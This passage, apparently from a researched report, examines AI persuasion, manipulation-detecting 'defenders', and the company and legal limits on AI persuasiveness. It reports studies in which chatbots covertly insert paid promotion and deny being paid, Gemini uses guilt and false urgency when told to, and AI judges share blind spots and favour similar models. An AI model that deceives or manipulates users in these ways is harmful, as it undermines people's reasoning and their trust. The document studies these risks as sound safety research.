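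An earlier proposal, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), tried to limit the work the honest side has to do. The 2018 theory assumed that an honest debater could take exponentially many steps, which for a problem of size 50 might mean 2^50, or more than a quadrillion. In the 2023 paper's debates, the honest side needs only a polynomial number, such as 50², or 2,500, even if the dishonest side can do exponentially more work. This approach suits questions that people could in principle settle by following a fixed procedure. A dishonest debater can still hide the mistake when debaters can divide up a question however they like.

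Prover-estimator debate is meant to address that problem. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Its opponent estimates how likely each one is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. If neither debater can tell which claim is false, the prover can't show that a 99% estimate for any particular claim is wrong, so the opponent doesn't lose for being honestly uncertain.

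This method works badly for arguments in which small errors add up. If each of 100 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of being right. If each is 99% likely, the chance is only 37%. The estimator therefore has to be extremely precise, or the argument must not depend on every step. The method is also designed for training AI systems, and someone deciding whether to buy a warranty would find it hard to follow.

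In an ordinary conversation, a defender could say that it can't find a mistake but can't confirm that the argument is right either, and suggest asking the persuader for a shorter one. A persuader with a good case can often provide it. The shop's assistant, for instance, could settle the matter by giving the failure rate. But some true conclusions need long arguments, and a person who refused to act on anything they couldn't check would have to reject most medical advice.

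## Can people trust the defender?

People would need a defender most for messages they can't judge themselves, so they would have to trust it, much as most patients trust their doctor because they can't check the doctor's reasoning. That trust would also make it unusually easy for the defender to manipulate them.

A defender needs to know a lot about its user, and a manipulator would want the same information. Jiang and colleagues' detector could recognise exploitation only when it had access to what the customer had disclosed, such as being short of money. Forethought's "guardian angel" would read its user's email and chats and notice when the user was tired or in a hurry.

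Alarms are also hard to dispute. If the washing-machine buyer's defender tells her that the shop's assistant is manipulating her, anything the assistant says to deny it will look like more manipulation.

A defender can also mislead by staying silent. Suppose 20% of sales messages are manipulative, and a buyer knows that her defender flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. When it doesn't flag a message, she can reasonably put the chance of manipulation below 3%. But if the defender's owner has secretly stopped it from flagging one shop's messages, the chance for those messages is still 20%, and she can't tell this from her screen.

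### An owner with something to sell

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when a chatbot's owner has a commercial interest. In the study, 179 Americans were asked to spend about half an hour using a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters, supposedly to assess its personality. One group saw no advertisements. For the other two, the software profiled each user from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and prompted the model to work it into its answers. One of these two groups also saw a "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advertisement.

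Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those who were shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it, and at most four people clicked on it. Among people who used GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested, those with unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful than those with no advertisements. Some participants thought the links to products were sources. One reported asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told no.

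The differences in ratings may be partly chance, because there were only about 30 people for each combination of model and advertising. The experiment also didn't measure purchases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* gives better evidence about choices. Its 2,012 participants each picked an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a random 20% of the products were sponsored. People who used an ordinary search engine picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, compared with 61.2% for people who used a chatbot. When the chatbot was told to hide its intent, people detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.

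Neither experiment tested a defender, but a defender's owner could do something similar with warnings. A company that sells advertising might give away a defender that is slightly quicker to flag messages from businesses that don't advertise with the company. Users would have even less reason to be suspicious than Tang and colleagues' participants did, because the defender would never recommend a product.

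### Wrong and still believed

An honest defender can also do harm if it is often wrong and people keep following its advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how quickly people stop trusting a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer to all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

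The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the fifth question. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Fifth question | Correct answers revealed? | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
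| Participant was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

When people didn't learn the correct answers, the model's record made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). In one of the experiments without feedback, people said afterwards that the consistently wrong model had made more errors than the consistently right one, but they had followed it just as often. Even people who learned the correct answers couldn't tell whether the model was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

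Trust seems to start high and fall only when people find out about mistakes. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers, without telling participants which they had. The first time participants disagreed with their adviser, 83% of those advised by GPT-5 switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a human.

These results may exaggerate the problem. The first three experiments used students from one American university, who earned nothing for correct answers and had five short conversations in one sitting. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where participants earned money for correct answers, people followed Claude less after confidently rejecting one of its wrong answers. The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments also argued for an answer, and people may respond differently to a warning. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study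 of something closer to a defender, software that monitors information for its user. The software helped people tell true from false, but when it was wrong, it steered them away from accurate content.

Users of a defender would get lopsided feedback. Someone who ignores a correct alarm about a scam finds out when they lose money, but someone who heeds a false alarm about a warranty may never learn that it was a good offer. People would also discover missed alarms more often than false ones. A defender could partly correct this by occasionally showing users practice messages with known answers, preferably chosen by someone other than its owner, and revealing whether its own verdict was right.

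### When the persuader talks the defender round

A defender that reads a persuader's arguments may come to believe them. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked language models 308 multiple-choice medical questions and then presented them with a doctor who disagreed. GPT-4o abandoned 31% of its correct answers when the doctor gave a plausible but invented argument for a wrong one. It corrected 93.5% of its wrong answers when the doctor gave a valid argument for the right one.

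So GPT-4o could somewhat tell good arguments from bad ones, but not well enough to be safe with a dishonest adviser. It initially got about 70% of the questions right. On these figures, a doctor who always gave a valid argument would raise that to about 98%, and one who always argued for a wrong answer would lower it to about 48%.

Newer models may judge arguments better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, was swayed nearly as easily by an unverified claim that the doctor had an excellent record. A model's reported confidence may not help people spot its mistakes. In one test, GPT-4o reported almost the same confidence in its wrong answers (91.5 out of 100) as in its right ones (92.0).

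Developers can train models to resist persuasion, with mixed results. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored at least 93% for robustness after such training, while Llama 3.3 70B scored no more than 46% on two sets of questions. AI Watchdog's detector uses the same Llama model without this training. Its task is easier than the ones in these experiments, because it labels one exchange at a time and nobody disputes its labels. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found that some models are much more susceptible than others, and that some changes of position lasted through eight unrelated interactions. A defender that remembers earlier conversations could therefore carry a persuader's influence into later ones.

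Having the defender look things up for itself is a better protection than simply making it stubborn. Zhu and colleagues point out that a stubborn defender would also ignore valid corrections. The shop's assistant might convince the defender that drums often fail, but repair records would show whether they do.

The defender's own reactions are also a poor guide to what will persuade its user. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments change minds. All eight were more resistant to persuasion when they observed an exchange than when they played the person being persuaded. A defender that observes may therefore be better protected, but it might also underestimate the danger to its user.

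### Shared blind spots

If the defender and the persuader run on the same model, they will both miss the same flaws in an argument. The defender may also be too lenient toward the persuader. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Similarly, Gemini found less brand bias in Google's models than other judges did.

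An obvious remedy is to use several defenders. Suppose each one misses 20% of manipulative messages. The table shows how often all of them miss the same message in two cases: when their mistakes are independent, and when 10% of manipulative messages contain a trick that none of them can detect.

| Number of defenders | All miss it, independent mistakes | All miss it, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
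| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |

If the defenders share a blind spot, adding a second defender helps a good deal, but adding more helps almost not at all. Their agreement would also reassure people more than it should.

Evidence conflicts on whether defenders from different companies make less similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same developer or used the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, so the problem may get worse as AI improves. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when models judged other models' answers, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both papers may be right, because they studied different tasks. Judging whether a message is manipulative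 is closer to the task in the second paper.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These high correlations are weak evidence that the models share blind spots, because forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they have no blind spot in common. Two people who gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction each time.

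Using different kinds of software may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgements and found that both kinds tended to go wrong in the same places. However, both applied the same criteria to the same text. Defenders would probably be more independent if they used different information. For example, one could look up repair rates while another checked who was paying for the shop's assistant.

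Several defenders would also raise more false alarms. If three defenders each wrongly flag 10% of ordinary messages, independently of each other, 27% of ordinary messages will get at least one flag. Requiring at least two flags would cut this to about 3%, but the defenders would then miss about 10% of manipulative messages, even without a shared blind spot.

### Separation, audits and loyalty

AI Watchdog runs separately from the chatbot it monitors. This separation is a sensible minimum, because a shop shouldn't be able to switch off alarms about its own assistant. But a separate company can have its own interests, and it may build its defender on the same model that the shop's assistant uses.

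Poonsiriwong and colleagues eventually want to run an open-weight model on the user's own device. This would protect privacy and prevent the developer from changing the defender unless the user installed an update. But their detector has 70 billion parameters, which would take up about 35 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each, far more than most phones have. A smaller detector, such as Jiang and colleagues' DeBERTa, would be much more practical.

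Having a copy of a model doesn't reveal what it was trained to overlook, but it lets anyone, including attackers, test the model. A defender that reads a user's messages, wherever it runs, also reads what the user's friends and relatives wrote.

Outside auditors could look for bias that no individual user would notice. They would have to test for it directly, because it may hardly affect scores on ordinary performance tests. When Tang and colleagues added advertisements to GPT-4o mini, its scores on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding changed by less than three percentage points. Participants also couldn't tell whether a brand appeared because somebody had paid for it or because it was common in the training data. The researchers think this ambiguity will make such advertising hard to audit.

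Auditors could test whether a defender favors its owner's partners by sending it identical sales messages under different company names and comparing how often it flags them. Suppose the defender flags 10% of the messages under partners' names and 12% of the same messages under other companies' names. Auditors would need to send about 3,800 messages under each kind of name to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is far too many for a person to compare, but software could do it easily.

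An audit like this would reveal the bias whether or not anybody intended it. Auditors could also measure how often the defender is wrong, and whether arguments change its verdicts. But the results would apply only to the version they tested. If the defender adapts to each user, auditors would have to create artificial users with realistic histories. If they used AI to decide which messages were manipulative, they might also miss whatever that AI misses.

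The law could also impose a duty of loyalty, requiring the defender's owner to put the user's interests first, as trustees must do for the people whose money they manage. The easiest part to enforce would be a ban on payments from companies whose messages the defender judges, because payments leave records. Tang and colleagues also want to forbid using language models to make subtle suggestions for paid promotion. It would be much harder to prove that a particular missed alarm was disloyal rather than an ordinary mistake.

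A duty of loyalty also doesn't prevent honest errors or shared blind spots, and it doesn't specify what loyalty requires when a user is changing their mind about religion or politics. Dai and Christiano couldn't settle that question. A loyal defender might protect the values its user had last year or help the user explore new ones.

### Who gets a good defender?

If better defenders cost more, the people who most need one may go without. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI outperformed human persuaders by more among people who knew relatively little about an issue. Forethought estimated that checking an hour of reading would cost between $1 and hundreds of dollars, so a thorough defender could cost far more than a basic one.

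Other people's defenders may help someone who has none. Suppose half the population has a defender that stops a certain scam. If scammers can't tell who is protected, their income falls by half and some may give up, which benefits everyone. But AI makes conversations so cheap that halving the income may not put many scammers off. If scammers can tell who is protected, they will concentrate on the people who aren't.

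A company could fund a free defender with advertising, but this would bring back the conflict of interest. Poorer users would then get the defender whose maker had the strongest reason to mislead them. Public funding would avoid this, though people might reasonably object to a government deciding which political messages to flag. Public funding would be less contentious for a defender that dealt only with fraud, and a small specialised detector might also be cheap enough for everyone.

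A defender may also trust some of the people who write to its user more than others. Zhu and colleagues found that all three models they tested were more likely to accept a medical opinion from an American doctor than the same opinion from doctors of the four other nationalities tested. A defender with the same bias might doubt an honest message because of the sender's nationality.

### Does relying on a defender weaken judgement?

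People who rely on software to spot manipulation may get worse at spotting it themselves, but the evidence for this is indirect. AI Watchdog's dismissable warnings made people less likely to follow manipulative suggestions, but no better at flagging manipulation. They might have been as vulnerable as before once the warnings stopped. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse.

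Jones and colleagues found that people who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better at resisting the AI's arguments, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not. If a defender made people less willing to think, their knowledge might not protect them. However, the link between enjoying thinking and resisting the AI is only a correlation, and the experiments didn't test whether using a defender changes people's willingness to think.

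The effect probably depends on how the defender gives its advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite one study in which people retained knowledge from AI recommendations only when they actively considered them. In another, assessments phrased as questions helped people judge information better than explanations did. A defender could therefore ask the buyer how often the drum would have to fail for the warranty to be worth £90, and give her the answer only if she wanted it. But most people don't want to work through a calculation every time they buy an appliance. AI Watchdog's compulsory replies also had no clear advantage over warnings that people could dismiss.

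Some loss of skill may be acceptable. People who rely on a spam filter may get worse at recognising spam, but they lose little as long as the filter works. Political and moral judgement is different because people have to decide for themselves what they value. A defender that decided for them would take over the decision it was meant to protect.

Researchers could test the objection by giving people a defender for several months, taking it away, and comparing their resistance to manipulation with that of people who never had one. They would also need to test how well both groups recognised honest advice, since people used to frequent alarms might have learned to distrust everything.

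## Should AI's power to persuade be limited?

Companies and governments could try to make AI less persuasive instead of giving people better defenders. Whether this would help depends partly on the parity claim. Supporters of limits can say that a good defender would also be a good manipulator, so nobody should build either. Opponents can reply that if this is true, limiting manipulation also limits defence.

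Suppose a woman has ten conversations a month with persuasive AI systems. Eight belong to companies that obey the law and two belong to scammers who don't. Each persuader would shift her opinion by 12 points, but her defender removes half of that. A new limit then cuts the law-abiding persuaders' effect from 12 points to 8. If a defender needs the ability to manipulate, the limit weakens her defender too, so that it removes only a quarter of the effect. (The numbers are invented.)

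| | Shift by law-abiding persuaders | Shift by scammers | Average over ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Limit, defender unaffected | 4 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Limit, defender weakened | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |

If the limit doesn't affect her defender, it is clearly worth having. If it weakens her defender, she ends up slightly worse off on average and much worse off against the scammers, who were probably the greater danger already. Even if the scammers obeyed the limit too, she would only be as well off as she was before it.

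The evidence on detectors favours the second row, at least for limits on manipulation. Jiang and colleagues' best detector couldn't write replies, but it needed manipulative ones to learn from, so a sensible limit would exempt research. A limit on persuasion in general would hinder defenders more, because a defender that argues back has to be persuasive even if it never manipulates. If what defenders need is general capability, a limit harms them only if it keeps them from using the best models.

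### Who would obey?

Limits can do little about a model that people have already downloaded. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models, warns that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) may let people remove its safeguards. Whatever rules the big companies followed, a propagandist could still retrain a small Llama model the way the *Levers* researchers did and shift opinions by about 9 points.

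Governments could require developers to test how persuasive a model can become before they release its weights. Developers would have to try retraining the model to be more persuasive, because attackers will do the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes plans for similar tests for other dangers, but it no longer lists persuasion among the dangers OpenAI tracks.

Law-abiding rivals can weaken a limit too. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

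This makes some sense, because withholding a tool that everyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one has a lot of influence over the rest. Google says its recommended security levels will do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

Still, a limit that only the big companies obeyed could protect people from a lot of AI persuasion, because popular chatbots already have an audience, while scammers and propagandists have to find one. A fairly small number of companies run those chatbots, and they are easy to locate and have money and reputations to lose.

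### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Anyone who writes a limit on AI persuasion has to decide what to measure. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics, which they call propensity, and how often people changed their minds or behaviour, which they call efficacy. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

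Participants considered a public policy, a choice between a steady investment fund and a risky one, or a choice between two health supplements. One sleeping tablet, for example, worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had few side effects. (The researchers had invented the funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.)

About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a secret goal of promoting one option but was told not to deceive anyone. The rest talked to Gemini when it had a secret goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. The table gives the share of people who ended up on the side that the cards or Gemini favoured, among those who initially leaned the other way. The percentages come from the study's counts.

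| Topic | Cards | Gemini with a secret goal | Gemini told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Gemini also changed some behaviour. In the finance experiments, 52% of people who read the cards staked a real bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked to Gemini. In the policy experiments, Gemini made people more willing to sign a petition but not reliably more willing to donate. It had no reliable effect on behaviour in the health experiments.

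An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Gemini used at least one of them in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it only had a secret goal. It used the tactics more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but persuaded 49% of its opponents instead of 46%. That three-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so the tactics may have helped somewhat. They helped more clearly in the health experiments, where Gemini without them did no better than the cards.

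Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to adopt Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, though, and Gemini may have tried guilt mainly on people who were already resisting.

A limit on propensity would forbid the eight tactics. Judging by the policy figures, it might remove most manipulative replies while leaving nearly as many people persuaded. That could still be worthwhile, because manipulation wrongs people by getting around their reasoning, even when it fails to persuade them. But the limit would still allow the washing-machine assistant to leave out the repair rate, which isn't one of the eight tactics.

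A limit on efficacy would restrict how many people's minds a model can change. It could apply to a model that persuades without using any of the listed tactics, but it would also apply to an honest model with good arguments.

Both are hard to enforce. The AI judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples of the tactics, but only 57% on a set chosen to include difficult cases. Measuring efficacy takes large experiments, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons of India with Britain and the United States. A company that tested its model only on Americans choosing investments would learn little about how it affects Indians choosing supplements.

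### Five kinds of limit

Limits on persuasion differ in what they would stop and what they would cost:

| Limit | What it would reduce | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training models to persuade | Models tuned to change opinions | Persuasiveness that comes with other abilities | Less research on new tricks |
| Training models not to manipulate | Lies, guilt trips and false urgency | Selective use of true facts | Overcautious answers |
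| Restricting who may use the strongest persuaders | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by approved users | Unequal power |
| Capping message length and speed | Floods of claims | Short misleading replies | Fewer useful details |
| Banning particular uses | Known abuses by identifiable companies | Criminals and new abuses | Disputes about what the ban covers |

A ban on training models specifically to persuade would do little harm to honest products, since few need such a model. But it would also have little effect on the best models, because using a reward model barely made commercial models more persuasive in the *Levers* experiments. The method worked much better on a small downloadable model, and a ban is hardest to enforce on models of that kind. The ban would also not cover other post-training that makes models more persuasive by accident.

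Training models not to manipulate looks more promising, because Jiang and colleagues found that models already differ greatly in how readily they push a sales goal. It also barely hinders defenders, who can argue honestly. But it doesn't prevent a lot of misleading persuasion, because a model can still mislead people with true facts, as in the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues.

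Restricting access is a normal way to handle dangerous tools. OpenAI lists "trust-based access" among its possible safeguards, which means giving a capability only to people who are unlikely to misuse it. This is difficult for persuasion because the strongest persuaders in the experiments were ordinary commercial models given at most a page or so of instructions. Restricting them would mean restricting general-purpose assistants. A model built specially to persuade, perhaps for research, would be much easier to restrict.

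Restricting access to AI models could give defenders an advantage by letting them use better models than persuaders do. But someone would have to decide who counts as a defender. A government that reserved the most persuasive models for trusted users would probably include itself among them.

Caps on length and speed have direct experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that they reduced AI's persuasiveness to that of coached debaters. This wasn't simply because people gave up on the slower AI, since their conversations with it averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted one. A regulator could easily check compliance by counting words and seconds.

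But a cap doesn't target manipulation. The washing-machine assistant misled its customer in two replies totalling 24 words, less than half the number a debater used in one reply. A cap on every chatbot would also make no sense for someone who wants a contract explained, so it would have to apply only in particular settings, such as sales or political campaigning. To avoid it, companies in those settings would have good reason to describe their chatbots as something else.

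Bans on particular uses leave the model's other uses unrestricted. Some are easy to define, such as a ban on posing as a bank or on taking undisclosed payment for recommendations. Investigators are also better placed than a detector to identify violations, because a detector may have only the washing-machine conversation to go on, while an investigator with legal powers can demand the assistant's instructions and the shop's contracts. But such bans mostly work after the damage is done, and they won't deter a scammer the police can't find.

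### Honest persuasion

Suppose 1,000 people describe the early signs of a stroke to a chatbot. If it simply gives them the facts, 700 call an ambulance. If it is more persuasive, 850 do. A limit that halved this extra effect would leave 75 people at home who would otherwise have called for help. (These numbers are invented too.)

The persuasive chatbot would exceed almost any limit on how effectively AI can persuade people. It might also break a crude rule against manipulative tactics, because it has to alarm people and tell them to hurry. This isn't manipulation, because the danger is real, but software that searches for appeals to fear may flag it anyway.

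Safeguards may already make health chatbots less useful. When Gemini had a secret goal but no instructions to manipulate, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments rated its helpfulness 2.71 out of 5 on health, compared with 3.90 on finance and 4.25 on policy. They also found it more repetitive on health. The researchers suggest that built-in safety rules on health topics may have made it stick too closely to its instructions. If so, those rules may have made it less persuasive as well as less helpful. The experiments weren't designed to test this, and the health task, which was about supplements, may just have been duller.

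A limit does less harm where honest persuaders are competing with each other. If every charity could use AI to ask for donations, much of what one gained might come from the others, so limiting them all might not greatly reduce total donations. The same is true of two parties in an election. But nobody is competing to persuade stroke patients to stay at home, so making AI less able to persuade them to go to hospital would only do harm.

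These cases are a reason to limit hidden aims and deception rather than persuasiveness itself. A health service can say openly that its chatbot is designed to encourage people to get treatment, and most patients would be glad that it does, but the shop would find it harder to admit that it told its assistant to leave out the repair rate.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks in its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023. In the April 2025 version, it tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI systems that improve themselves. For each of these, OpenAI sets capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. It also lists other risks that need more research, and Zvi objected that persuasion isn't on that list either.

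OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the harm to happen, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be something people couldn't have caused with the tools available around 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

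OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. Severity seems the most likely, because no experiment has shown harm close to that scale. Persuasion also tends to work slowly, and the effects of a single conversation mostly fade. But a country can't easily rerun an election, and a propagandist in 2021 couldn't hold a million skilled conversations at once. The harm is also hard to measure. Researchers can detect a shift of 13 points, but nobody knows how many points would be catastrophic.

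OpenAI's other reason is that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe gave Fortune a similar interpretation, that persuasion might become a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI's examples of its own contribution include its work on standards and state laws for showing where digital content comes from. This may help with faked photographs, but labelling text as AI-generated barely reduced its persuasive effect in the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues.

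OpenAI still forbids customers to use its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, investigates influence operations, and has rules against manipulation in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

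The Preparedness Framework may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's 1 September assessment of its Astra model, still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the April 2026 version, a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in severe, large-scale harm. Google calls the level exploratory and gives no figure for "substantially".

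The level therefore depends on both how well the manipulation works and how much harm it does, so a model could use guilt trips often without reaching it. It covers only misuse, where people use a model to cause harm, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that manipulates on its own initiative. Google could still release a model that reached the level to the public, but would first have to add safeguards and argue in writing that the remaining risk was acceptable. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

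Google recommends only moderate security against the theft of such a model, on the grounds that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that "social defenses" against large-scale misuse are viable. So one of the main company limits on manipulation is already based on the assumption that defences will work. There is some evidence that general warnings do, but defenders with real detectors have barely been tested outside small experiments.

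### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or purposely manipulative techniques, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A customer who wastes about £75 on a poor warranty has probably not suffered significant harm. If a million customers do the same, they lose £75 million between them, and it is less clear how the law should treat that. Akbulut and colleagues argue more generally that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

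China's rules on human-like AI services, which date from July 2026, apply to one type of product. Such services are a natural target because of how some companion apps respond when users try to leave. But rules for human-like services may not cover a shopping assistant that doesn't present itself as a friend.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Companies that follow it assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the code and a Californian law, so the framework includes a risk that OpenAI had dropped from its own list. It describes this risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", for example through election interference.

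The bar for severe harm is also much lower in this document, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A single-incident threshold fits an explosion better than a million separate conversations that each do a little damage.

OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. It has no tiers for manipulation because it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

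Monitoring can catch things that no laboratory test would reveal, such as an influence operation that is visible only in how thousands of accounts behave together. But monitoring detects manipulation only after people have been exposed to it, and OpenAI can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Google DeepMind's experiments show that testing before release is possible, although repeating nine studies with 10,101 people for every new model would be a lot of work.
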